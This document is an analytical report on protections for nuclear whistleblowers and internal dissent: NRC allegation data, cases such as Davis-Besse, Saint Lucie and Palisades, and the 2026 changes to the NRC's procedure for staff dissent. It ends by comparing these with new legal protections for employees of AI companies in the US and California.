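Nearly all outside reports to the NRC about reactors seem to come from people with direct knowledge of the plant. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* (2026) counts allegations from current and former employees, contractors' workers and anonymous sources. At the 24 plants where these counts can be compared with the totals, these sources made 108 of the 111 allegations in 2024 and 2025. The NRC assumes that anonymous sources work at the plant, which is probably true of most of them.

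Many of the concerns are about how managers behave, not about equipment. Retaliation was the largest category in 2024. Wrongdoing came second, or first if it includes falsified records and counterfeit parts, and discouragement from speaking up came third. Engineering, fire protection, maintenance and electrical concerns all fell outside the 13 most common categories, which made up four-fifths of the total. Equipment problems could still be common, because workers may take fewer of them to the NRC if they trust their employer more to fix equipment than to investigate a manager.

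### How often the NRC finds that the concern was true

Between 2020 and 2024 the NRC substantiated 18 to 26 per cent of reactor concerns a year, averaging about 22 per cent. Its 2024 figure of 18 per cent is higher than the 14 per cent in the table, probably because the annual report includes problems that companies reported themselves and leaves out unfinished cases.

A substantiation rate of about one in five does not mean that most people who go to the NRC are mistaken, because an unsubstantiated concern may be false, too vague to check, or true without breaking any requirement. The rate varies widely by site. The NRC substantiated at least one concern in eight of the ten allegations it received in 2023 about River Bend in Louisiana, but in only one of the eight it received in 2024 about Sequoyah in Tennessee.

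Concerns about nuclear materials are substantiated more often, at an average of 47 per cent over the same five years. Many come from consumers who notice radioactive products, such as gunsights, for sale online. It is much easier to check whether a seller has a licence than to establish why a manager transferred an engineer.

Retaliation concerns seldom produce a finding quickly. Of every 100 that the NRC received about reactors in 2024, about 41 made a prima facie showing. By 30 April 2025, about 11 of those 41 had closed, 9 of them because the worker withdrew after the NRC had offered mediation or an investigation. The other 30 were still open, and the NRC had not yet substantiated any of the concerns.

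The lack of findings means little while most of the serious cases are still open. The withdrawals are more worrying, though the NRC's report does not give the workers' reasons. Some may have found other jobs or decided that the dispute was not worth a year of their time. Others may have been unwilling to let the NRC give their names to the employer.

### What the counts leave out

A substantiated concern may be anything from a paperwork error to a dangerous defect, and the published totals do not separate them. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* (2026) lists only three allegations about operating reactors that led to a violation, an order or similar action between January 2022 and June 2026. The NRC substantiated 127 of the allegations it received from 2022 to 2025. The list may be incomplete, and a licensee can repair a defect without the NRC taking formal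 action. Still, the small number suggests that most substantiated concerns were not serious violations.

It is also hard to find out what the NRC's staff or the licensee fixed because of an allegation. The NRC sends the closure letter to the worker, does not publish its letter to the licensee, and leaves the complaint out of its inspection reports. This secrecy protects workers, but it also hides the programme's successes. If a plant replaced a faulty valve because a mechanic called the NRC, the public record would show only that inspectors had found a faulty valve.

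The totals leave out concerns that supervisors resolve, which may be most concerns. They also leave out many concerns about hospitals and other users of radioactive materials, because the NRC passes these to the states that regulate those users. Thirteen state programmes that the NRC reviewed in 2024 had received 182 allegations in a year.

The totals also cannot show whether Section 211 caused anyone to report. Some people would have called the NRC without legal protection, and a worker whose name stays secret may never need it. Others may call only because they know they could challenge a dismissal. The NRC does not record whether legal protection affected a person's decision to call.

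The NRC uses the counts mainly to look for plants where workers may be afraid to speak to their managers. It compares the number of reports from onsite sources at each plant with the median, which was three in 2024, and allows for the size of the workforce. A site with one reactor qualifies for a closer look if it has at least seven such reports, a site with two reactors if it has at least ten, and a site with three if it has at least fourteen.

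Two plants passed the threshold in 2024. At Quad Cities in Illinois, allegations rose from 3 to 11, but inspectors who interviewed 179 people concluded that workers felt free to raise concerns. At Saint Lucie in Florida, where the increase was larger, inspectors confirmed through interviews that the operations department had a chilled work environment.

Low counts do not trigger a closer look, although they can be just as ambiguous. The NRC's tables show no outside allegations about Seabrook in New Hampshire from the start of 2024 to September 2026, which could mean that its workers are content or that they are afraid to raise concerns.

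The NRC is cutting back the inspections that help it tell the difference. The interviews at Quad Cities were part of a regular inspection of how the plant finds and fixes problems. Under changes the commissioners approved in 2026, two inspectors instead of four will do this work once every three years, and they will look only at the licensee's system for correcting problems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

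The NRC also plans to close its separate Office of Enforcement and move the central allegations staff into the offices that oversee reactors and nuclear materials, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026). The NRC acknowledged that this would reduce efficiency somewhat but expected strong oversight to keep decisions consistent. The move could bring allegations staff closer to the inspectors who check the concerns. But it would also put them under managers responsible for the rest of reactor oversight, who may have less time for a worker's complaint as inspection resources shrink.

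## Internal reporting channels and surveys of willingness to speak

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) hired an outside firm, Quality Technology Company, to interview workers in confidence at its unfinished Watts Bar plant. The workers raised more than 5,000 concerns. Section 210 had protected them for over six years by then, but many had evidently been waiting for someone to ask, or had told a supervisor without result. TVA set up a permanent office for employees' concerns the next year. The first Watts Bar reactor did not enter commercial service until 1996.

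Other companies were trying similar schemes. Comanche Peak already had SAFETEAM, and Joseph Macktal took his complaints there in 1985. Such offices are now usually called employee concerns programmes, and most American nuclear plants have one.

### How an employee concerns programme works

The programme is a fallback to a plant's main channel, the corrective action programme. Anyone can write up a problem there, and managers must rank it, assign it to someone and record the repair. A plant may log thousands of these reports a year, most of them routine.

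Suppose the inspector who found the bad welds reports them, but her supervisor closes the report without a repair. She can take the matter to the concerns programme by phone, in writing or in person. The programme typically has a small staff, and its manager should report to a senior executive, not to anyone in charge of the work. The staff write down her concern, check that they have understood it, and either investigate it themselves or have someone outside her department do it. The welds also go back into the corrective action system, without her name. Afterwards, the staff should tell her what they found and what the company will do about it.

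Staff who handle internal reports keep a worker's name from anyone who does not need it. The worker can also report anonymously, but then staff may be unable to ask her questions or tell her the result. On a small crew, colleagues may guess who complained anyway.

The programme's staff work for the company an employee is complaining about, so their independence depends heavily on whom they report to. At some weapons contractors, they report to the legal department. Independence is not enough if managers ignore the programme's findings, and the NRC criticised TVA for this, among other things, in the Henderson case.

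### What the NRC encourages and what it requires

In its May 1996 policy statement, the NRC asks licensees to make employees comfortable raising concerns with their supervisors, and to offer another channel they can trust to those who are not. The NRC expects workers normally to report concerns to their employer first, because the employer can fix the problem fastest, but they may go to the NRC at any time. Guidance from August 2005 gives more detail on training supervisors, running a concerns programme and checking whether employees trust it.

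The guidance, like the policy, is not binding. Appendix B requires licensees to identify and correct defects, such as bad welds, promptly, so a plant must have a system for doing this. Plants generally do not have to provide an office for employees who are afraid to report defects, unless the NRC orders one, as it did in effect at Millstone.

The NRC took the same approach in a broader policy on safety culture in June 2011. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the agency had declared a positive safety culture important but done nothing to require one. There is a reasonable case for leaving it voluntary, since requiring an office and a phone number would not make anyone trust them. A rule could still require that the programme's staff not report to the company's lawyers.

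### Whether plants with better survey results run better

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared employees' attitudes with performance at 63 of the 65 American nuclear plant sites. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC, and Koves for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety organisation.

In summer 2010 the survey went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, including long-term contractors. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48 per cent responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. They rated statements about their plant from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The final analysis used 60 statements in nine groups. One group measured willingness to raise concerns, for example with a statement about whether people were afraid to report their own mistakes to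 a supervisor.

Most answers were favourable. People agreed most strongly that safety was their personal responsibility (an average of 6.54) and least strongly that management was committed to it (5.07). The statements about management included one that the plant routinely rewarded people for reporting safety problems. Willingness to raise concerns averaged 5.81.

Morrow and her colleagues then correlated each site's average scores with its performance in 2010 and 2011. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that plants with better scores tended to have fewer problems. The table shows the results for the whole survey and for willingness to raise concerns, with an asterisk marking each statistically significant result.

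| Performance measure | Whole survey, 2010 | Whole survey, 2011 | Willingness, 2010 | Willingness, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* | −0.29* | −0.31* |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* | −0.16 | −0.38* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* | −0.31* | −0.24 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* | −0.22 | −0.36* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 | −0.37* | −0.16 |
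| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Accidents injuring staff | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.21 |

Sites where people were more willing to speak did somewhat better on every measure, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Only the link with unplanned shutdowns was statistically significant in both years.

The result for allegations is useful for interpreting the NRC's ambiguous counts. Sites where employees felt free to raise concerns in 2010 tended to have fewer allegations made to the NRC in 2011, which fits the agency's view that a surge can mean workers have lost trust in the internal channels. But willingness to raise concerns accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation in allegations between sites (the square of the correlation). The weaker correlation in 2010 may be partly due to one site that had 66 allegations,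 when the average was six.

None of this proves that a better culture made the plants run better. Employees took the survey in mid-2010, when they already knew about some of that year's shutdowns, and this may have lowered the scores. The 2011 figures are better evidence because the survey came before them. But old equipment and a tight budget could make staff unhappy one year and cause breakdowns the next, without the unhappiness causing the breakdowns. The full analysis also included 220 correlations, so some would look significant by chance.

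The survey also got no response from more than half of the people it invited, and the most frightened may have been among them. Reactor accidents are too rare to study this way, so the researchers had to use lesser problems, such as unclean water in the plant. Those problems are a different matter from whether employees would report a serious defect that could shut the plant.

Reviews of research in other industries, cited by Morrow and colleagues, found similar results, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety culture and accidents or injuries. The *Interpretive Guide* from EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, takes a newer approach and follows one contractor over time. The contractor's survey scores improved in several categories between 2017 and 2020, and some were significantly correlated with its performance data. But with one contractor and two surveys, it is hard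 to separate the effect of culture from other changes in those years, including the start of the pandemic.

### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the reactor's head, the steel lid of the vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the operators would have had to rely on emergency systems to keep the fuel cool.

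The leak had lasted for years, and many people had seen signs of it. Rust-coloured deposits covered part of the head during the refuelling of 2000. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month. Section 211 and 10 CFR 50.7 protected all of these employees, even if they reported only to their own managers. There is no public record of anyone taking the problem to the NRC before the hole was discovered.

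Employees did report the deposits and clogged filters through the corrective action programme, but managers treated them as maintenance nuisances. Many at the plant believed that dry boric acid on a hot surface did little harm. FirstEnergy, the owner, later concluded that its managers had put production first and done the minimum to satisfy the regulator. Fear may have played a part, but there is stronger evidence that people did not recognise the danger or did not expect anyone to act, and Section 211 does not address either problem.

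The NRC did no better. In 2001 it asked plants of Davis-Besse's type to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. The company later paid a $5.45 million fine, more than twice the one at Millstone, and $28 million under an agreement with federal prosecutors.

Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system, is the hardest person in the case to judge. He pressed for a proper cleaning of the head in 2000. The crew ran out of time before removing all the deposits, but he signed a record indicating that the work was complete. The following year he helped prepare the company's assurances to the NRC about its past inspections. FirstEnergy fired him in 2002.

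Siemaszko said he lost his job for raising safety concerns, and that managers had refused him the time to finish the cleaning. His supporters saw him as a scapegoat for his superiors' decisions. The NRC banned him from nuclear work for five years, and in 2008 a federal jury convicted him of misleading the agency. A judge sentenced him to probation.

Both accounts could be partly true. An engineer can argue for the right repair, lose the argument and then help to cover up the result. Protection from retaliation by his employer would not have excused him for giving the regulator false information. To stay safe, he would have had to record that the cleaning was unfinished and tell the NRC if his managers did nothing.

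### The operators at Saint Lucie

At Saint Lucie, a two-reactor plant in Florida, allegations from onsite sources rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. They included ten concerns about discouragement from speaking up, six about retaliation and five about the corrective action programme. Most came from the company's employees rather than contractors.

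In a routine inspection that ended in June that year, an NRC team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. They felt free to raise concerns, but most were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the employee concerns programme. A specialist in safety culture also led NRC interviews that year with about 75 people in operations, the department that runs the reactors. Most operators said they would not raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command, and the team blamed the behaviour of senior managers.

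If the NRC had relied on the 12 interviews, it would have concluded that the plant was healthy. A site-wide survey average could also have hidden the problem, since frightened workers in one department have little effect on the average.

The concerns programme detected an increase in complaints from operations, but it recorded no complaints of retaliation in a year when the NRC received six. Workers who thought the company had punished them apparently did not want to tell the company. The NRC substantiated none of the six complaints, and a third of the complainants decided not to continue. A group of employees can therefore be afraid to speak even when nobody has proved that a manager retaliated.

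In March 2025 inspectors returned, interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems. The NRC recorded only three onsite allegations in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026. The interviews make it more likely that allegations were low because conditions had improved than because people had given up raising concerns, although plant managers knew the NRC was watching.

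### Two chilled departments at Palisades

The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan closed in May 2022. Its current owner, Holtec International, is preparing to restart it, which would make it the first American reactor to return to service after closing for decommissioning. As the work progressed, more people took concerns to the NRC.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
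| Onsite allegations about Palisades | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

The 2026 figure was the highest for any operating plant site in the country. Some of the rise was to be expected, because a plant preparing to restart needs many more workers than a closed one. But eight allegations would already have qualified a single-reactor site for a closer look under the NRC's 2024 threshold.

On 20 July 2026 the NRC began a special inspection, prompted by its routine inspections and other information. It gave the results in a letter of 13 October, published with the *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026). The inspectors found no violations and reported that most staff felt free to raise safety concerns. In two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, employees were hesitant to use all the available channels for fear of retaliation. Managers could have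 learned of the problem from the corrective action programme, the employee concerns programme and other sources, but their actions had not fixed it.

NRC (2026) called the document a "Chilling Effect Letter" in its announcement. The agency typically sends one when it concludes that a workplace is "chilled", meaning that employees feel discouraged from raising safety concerns, and that this needs correction. But it sent none in 2024, even over the Saint Lucie plant.

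The NRC said it remained confident that the problem would not affect the restart, because there were other safeguards, such as independent checks of work and oversight by supervisors. This is less reassuring than it would be for most departments, because quality assurance staff are themselves one of the plant's independent checks, and supply chain staff help make sure it buys the right parts. However, the inspectors found that people throughout the plant followed procedures and understood that they should stop and ask when unsure.

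The NRC asked Holtec to tell the workforce about the letter and to have an independent organisation with nuclear experience evaluate the workplace. The evaluators had to question enough people, from enough parts of the plant, to support meaningful conclusions. Holtec first had to send the NRC a plan within 30 days. The plan had to explain how Holtec would keep the plant safe in the meantime, check whether other departments had the same problem, and measure whether its remedies worked. It also had to cover the effectiveness of the corrective action and employee concerns programmes.

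Managers at Palisades have made similar promises before. Michigan Public (2014) reported that managers told regulators at a meeting that they were taking concerns about a chilled work environment very seriously and had a plan to correct it. Chris Malich, a former security worker, replied that he had heard such promises "over and over" and that nothing changed. Jessica Tenhagen said she believed the plant had fired her the month before for raising concerns about excessive overtime and safety. The plant had a different owner then, so these complaints are not evidence against Holtec, but they are a reason to judge the new plan by later interviews rather than its wording.

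Holtec's plan was due on 12 November. On 30 November, World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that the company had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and closed the reactor. Fadi Diya, the executive the NRC had addressed its letter to, said that "our focus remains firmly on safety", but he was talking about the restart in general, not answering the letter.

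The NRC made a restart at Millstone conditional on better treatment of employees. Millstone was a much worse workplace than Palisades, with a long record of retaliation, so a milder response at Palisades is defensible. But the letter contains requests rather than conditions for restarting, and Holtec may be running the reactor before the independent evaluators finish their interviews.

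## Dissent by the regulator's own staff

When Robert Pollard disagreed with his managers at the NRC in 1976, he resigned and went on television. NRC employees can now dissent formally without resigning, and do so about ten times a year or less. In March 2026 the agency cut the time it allows for these cases from months to weeks.

NRC staff have less legal protection than the plant workers they oversee, because the government is immune from their claims under Section 211 despite the 2005 amendment. Staff who suspect retaliation can go to the agency's Inspector General or the Office of Special Counsel.

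### How an employee can dissent

The NRC expects its staff to settle most disagreements by talking. Under its open door policy, an employee can ask to meet any manager, including the chairman, as the NRC (2014) explained on its blog.

If talking fails and the disputed document is still a draft, the employee can refuse to sign it and attach reasons, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Many documents need several signatures. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed one inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*, and any of them could have objected.

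The NRC (2020) set out the procedure for objecting to a document in a directive. The document's author, contributors and reviewers can all use it, but contractors cannot. The employee normally submits a form within five business days of announcing the objection. A senior manager above the person due to sign the document approves the agency's response. The directive set no deadline for completing the process and barred managers from blaming the employee if the document came out late. An employee can also ask to have their name taken off the document, but that does not start a formal review.

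Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. The employee describes the position, explains what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency does not change it, and can nominate people for a review panel. The panel normally has three members, including one from the employee's list. As far as possible, its members should not have helped to form the disputed position. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the issues before the review begins.

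The table shows the time limits in the directive that the NRC (2023) used until this year. These limits were goals that the agency could extend.

| Step | Goal in business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Appoint the panel | 10 |
| Panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| Senior manager decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

An employee who lost had 15 business days to appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's top staff official. Contractors could not appeal. The agency aimed to complete appeals within 77 business days. An employee who still disagreed with the decision had to carry out any work that followed from it.

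The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and may be judging a subordinate's work or their own. This happened after an emergency diesel generator was badly damaged at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in December 2016. The licence let the reactor run for 10 days with one of its two generators out of service. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the extensions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the final decision lay with the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which is responsible for reactor licences.

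### Delay and fear of reprisal

Staff have complained about delays and the risk to their careers for a quarter of a century. In 2000 the Inspector General found that differing professional opinions could take years to resolve, and that staff had a "strong perception" that filing one would harm their careers (*Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*). Two years later a review panel told the commissioners that the process was effective but had a lot of room for improvement. Many filers had found it valuable, while others criticised the delays, the quality of the panels and the lack of feedback (NRC (2002)).

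In a 2014 survey of dissenters, three quarters reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities and 25 per cent thought they had missed a promotion, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32 per cent said managers had fully considered their views before deciding. So few people file dissents that a handful of answers can change these percentages a great deal, and the figures may leave out dissenters who suffered no ill effects. But the Inspector General's office substantiated several of the claims about performance reviews.

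Surveys of the whole workforce avoid the problem of small numbers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that 13 per cent of NRC staff in 2015 said they could not disclose a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal, a share that had risen every year since 2010. Only 15 per cent said they were willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53 per cent thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The last two figures are harder to interpret, because someone who would rather talk to a supervisor than fill in a form is not necessarily afraid, and people can misjudge what their colleagues would do.

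The NRC's Office of Enforcement studied reprisal against the agency's own staff. Its report, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that perceptions of reprisal might stop employees from raising concerns. It also said the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive or that the agency had a chilled work environment. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists drew the opposite conclusion from the study in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018).

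Lochbaum's reading is closer to the standard the NRC applies to nuclear plants. At Saint Lucie, for example, the NRC did not need proof of retaliation to find a chilled environment. But most of the operators there were unwilling to speak up, which is much worse than 13 per cent of the NRC's own staff being unwilling.

It is harder to find out how often dissenters win. A manager may give way in the informal stage, and the employee then withdraws the case. Another manager may reject the dissent but order some of the work the employee wanted. In 2018 an NRC project collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reports that the agency's tracking data confirmed that cases were slow but could not be used to test the other complaints. Senior managers told the project that they would keep the procedures even if no dissent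 ever changed a decision, because staff deserved a formal answer.

### Michael Peck and the faults at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast. In 2008 scientists discovered a fault, the Shoreline, less than a mile from the reactors. The utility, Pacific Gas & Electric, studied it and two other nearby faults, and reported in 2011 that the three faults could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes specified in its licence.

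The dispute was about which earthquake to compare the newly studied faults with. Engineers measure shaking as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. The licence required the plant to shut down safely after shaking of 0.4 g. In the 1970s, after geologists found the larger Hosgri fault offshore, the utility had also analysed the plant for 0.75 g, but with less conservative methods. The newly studied faults could produce up to about 0.7 g, which is above the 0.4 g in the licence but below the 0.75 g in the Hosgri analysis.

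Peck argued that the 0.4 g earthquake was the one that applied, so the utility had to show that its equipment met the stricter rules at the higher level of shaking or get its licence amended. He refused to concur in an inspection report in 2012 and filed a differing professional opinion in 2013, arguing that the reactors should not run until the utility had done one or the other. His managers replied that the Hosgri analysis already covered the new faults and that there was no immediate safety problem. The reactors kept running throughout the dispute, and the agency rejected his opinion and then, in September 2014, his appeal.

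Peck's dispute with the NRC resembles the one George Galatis had at Millstone. Peck's main argument was that the utility had not done the analysis the plant's licence required, while the NRC's was that the plant was safe, and these could both be true. His case went through every stage the agency offers, which took more than a year, but the managers who made the final decision had already accepted the utility's approach.

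### The dam above Oconee

Richard Perkins and Larry Criscione, engineers in the NRC's research office, went outside these procedures with their concerns about flooding at the Oconee nuclear plant, whose three reactors stand downstream of the Jocassee Dam. In the early 1990s the plant's owner, Duke, calculated that a dam failure could flood the site to a depth of more than 16 feet. A wall about five feet high protected the building that housed the last-resort equipment for cooling all three reactors. If the flood disabled that equipment along with the normal systems, the fuel could melt.

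Perkins led a 2011 study of the danger that dam failures posed to American nuclear plants. The NRC published it in March 2012 with large parts blacked out, saying that terrorists might use the information. That September, Perkins complained to the Inspector General that the agency was really hiding how slowly it had acted. A few days later, Criscione wrote to the NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, and sent copies to members of Congress. He argued that the agency had known about the risk for years and had let Duke take too long to deal with it.

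The Inspector General's office then investigated Criscione for releasing the information, and federal prosecutors declined to bring a case. The investigation may have been proper, since his letter discussed material the NRC had marked as sensitive. Colleagues who watched it would still have learned that they could be investigated for writing to Congress.

Duke eventually improved the site's flood defences. How much the two engineers contributed is unclear, because the NRC was already pressing Duke when they wrote, and after the Fukushima accident it ordered every plant to reassess its flood risk. The public did learn of the danger from their letters.

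### The seven engineers and the missing phase

In February 2016, seven of the NRC's electrical engineers filed a public petition against their own agency, using the same procedure as Galatis. Their concern dated from January 2012, when a part broke in the switchyard of the Byron plant in Illinois.

Plants receive power from the grid on three conductors, called phases. At Byron, one of them failed. The plant's protective devices would have started the emergency diesel generators if the voltage had collapsed, but enough voltage remained on the other two phases that the devices did not detect the fault. Motors cannot run properly on unbalanced power, and pumps began to shut off automatically. The operators took about eight minutes to identify the problem and disconnect the plant from the grid, after which the generators started.

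Almost every American plant had the same weakness. The owners had agreed to a voluntary repair programme, but four years after Byron most had not finished. The engineers asked the NRC to order the owners to correct the fault promptly or shut their reactors down. The agency did not issue the order but let the voluntary programme continue, and plants installed equipment to detect a lost phase.

Nobody seriously disputed that the fault was real. As at Oconee, the staff and their managers disagreed about how long plants could safely run before the owners fixed it. The managers may have been right, since operators who knew about Byron would recognise the problem sooner. But a procedure that takes six months or more is badly suited to a dispute about urgency, which may be one reason these nine engineers went elsewhere.

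### The revision of March 2026

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up reactor licensing, Congress told the NRC to consider updating its procedure for differing opinions so that the procedure's effects on decisions and schedules were "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". The executive order of May 2025 added pressure for efficiency.

On 6 March 2026, the NRC introduced new procedures for handling staff dissent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences, which had taken 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15. The goal for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff first rank each dissent by safety importance and check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. Reviewers then work only on that dissent until they finish.

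Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that reviews had been slow and that "many of these issues are not all that safety significant". He said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. The NRC had tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days.

Former commissioners, managers and staff had made a similar case at a June 2025 workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports new reactors. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports that participants considered the procedures vital but thought they used too many resources on minor matters. "I shudder to think about what would happen if you didn't have a DPO," one said. Some filers only wanted the agency to record their view, which should not take six months.

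Faster reviews can also help dissenters. At Palo Verde, the reactor had permission to run for 62 days with a broken generator. A review lasting 135 business days, or 27 weeks, could not finish until long after that permission expired. Under the new limits, the dissenters could have had a decision before then.

The weakness of the new system is that it starts by ranking issues by their importance to safety, which is often what is in dispute. Peck's managers believed the Hosgri analysis covered the new faults, so they would presumably have ranked his dissent low and given it a short review. The old directive gave a panel 75 business days to investigate, and in it the NRC warned against a "schedule-driven process" that overlooked the complexity of an issue. A panel that has to read the analyses, interview people and perhaps consult outside experts will struggle to finish in three or four weeks.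 The two trials are weak evidence that a panel can work that fast, because both were non-concurrences.

Refusing to review the same issue twice is sensible if the agency makes an exception for significant new information, as it did under the old rules. Without that exception, staff could not have reopened the question of earthquakes at Diablo Canyon when scientists found another fault.

Faster reviews also do not reduce fear of reprisal. The procedures were never a large part of the agency's workload, at about ten cases a year among thousands of decisions. Dissents that staff never file may be the greater loss.

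### Dissent during the rewriting of the rules

The NRC is now making more decisions that its staff might want to challenge, and it has fewer experienced people to review them. GAO's *Nuclear Power* reports that the agency had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement.

In February 2026 King asked the commissioners to approve changes that, together with earlier ones, would cut direct inspection hours at reactors by 38 per cent. He also proposed raising the threshold at which inspectors document a minor problem. At least one employee filed a formal objection, called a non-concurrence, about the threshold, according to King (2026), *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. The commissioners received the objection and the manager's answer, but the NRC did not release either to the public.

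Another person at the NRC disclosed information outside the agency about its review of the requirement that radiation doses be as low as reasonably achievable. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), investigators concluded that an employee or contractor had apparently broken agency policy, but could not identify them. The person's motive is unknown. In July the NRC proposed removing the requirement.

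On 18 September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, wrote to its chairman, Ho Nieh. In the letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under the executive order. They asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion filed about this work, and for managers' responses. They also asked what would make the NRC restore a requirement it had removed.

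The dissents would help Congress see which changes the agency's own specialists consider unsafe. Publishing them could discourage employees from filing if they expect to be named in a political dispute. The NRC could reduce that risk by removing names, as its rules already allow for differing professional opinions. Murray and Kaptur asked for an answer within 15 days, by 3 October, but no reply appears to be public.

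## What the nuclear record implies for laws protecting AI company employees

No federal law in the United States protects employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies the way Section 211 protects nuclear workers. California has protected some AI company employees since January 2026, and the European Union has applied its general whistleblower rules to AI since August. A federal bill has been in committee since May 2025. Lawmakers have avoided some of the mistakes Congress made in 1978. But no American regulator can yet keep an AI system switched off until its developer treats employees better, as the NRC did with Millstone's reactors.

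### The laws and the bill

Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in the US Senate. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed it as in committee in June 2026, and no later vote appears to be public. The bill would protect employees who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists, and could report it to a regulator, the police, Congress or a supervisor.

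Employees would first complain to the Labor Department. If it reached no final decision within 180 days, they could take the case to a federal jury. Nuclear workers have to wait a year, and Walter Tamosaitis needed an appeals court to confirm his right to a jury. An employee who won would get the job back and receive twice the lost pay with interest, plus damages and legal costs.

However, the bill gives employees only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, half as long as nuclear workers have, because it borrows the department's procedure from a 2000 law that protects airline workers. The bill's own limits of three to ten years apply only to lawsuits, and nobody can sue without first complaining to the department. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by two groups that support the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) list only the longer limits. An employee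 who relied on those could lose a good case by filing late, as Vera English did. Under the airline law, an employer must obey OSHA's reinstatement order even while contesting it, which is one large advantage over Section 211.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job may not qualify. Late amendments removed contractors from the protection, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised these changes.

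SB 53 is stronger on procedure. Employees can go straight to court and ask for a temporary order against the employer, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on their colleagues. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors every quarter. The NRC only encourages most reactor owners to have such a channel.

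In New York, by contrast, lawmakers removed the employee protection section from the state's AI safety law in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original law, the RAISE Act of December 2025, protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. The list of contents in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) shows no such section in the version that takes effect in January 2027. Workers in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law.

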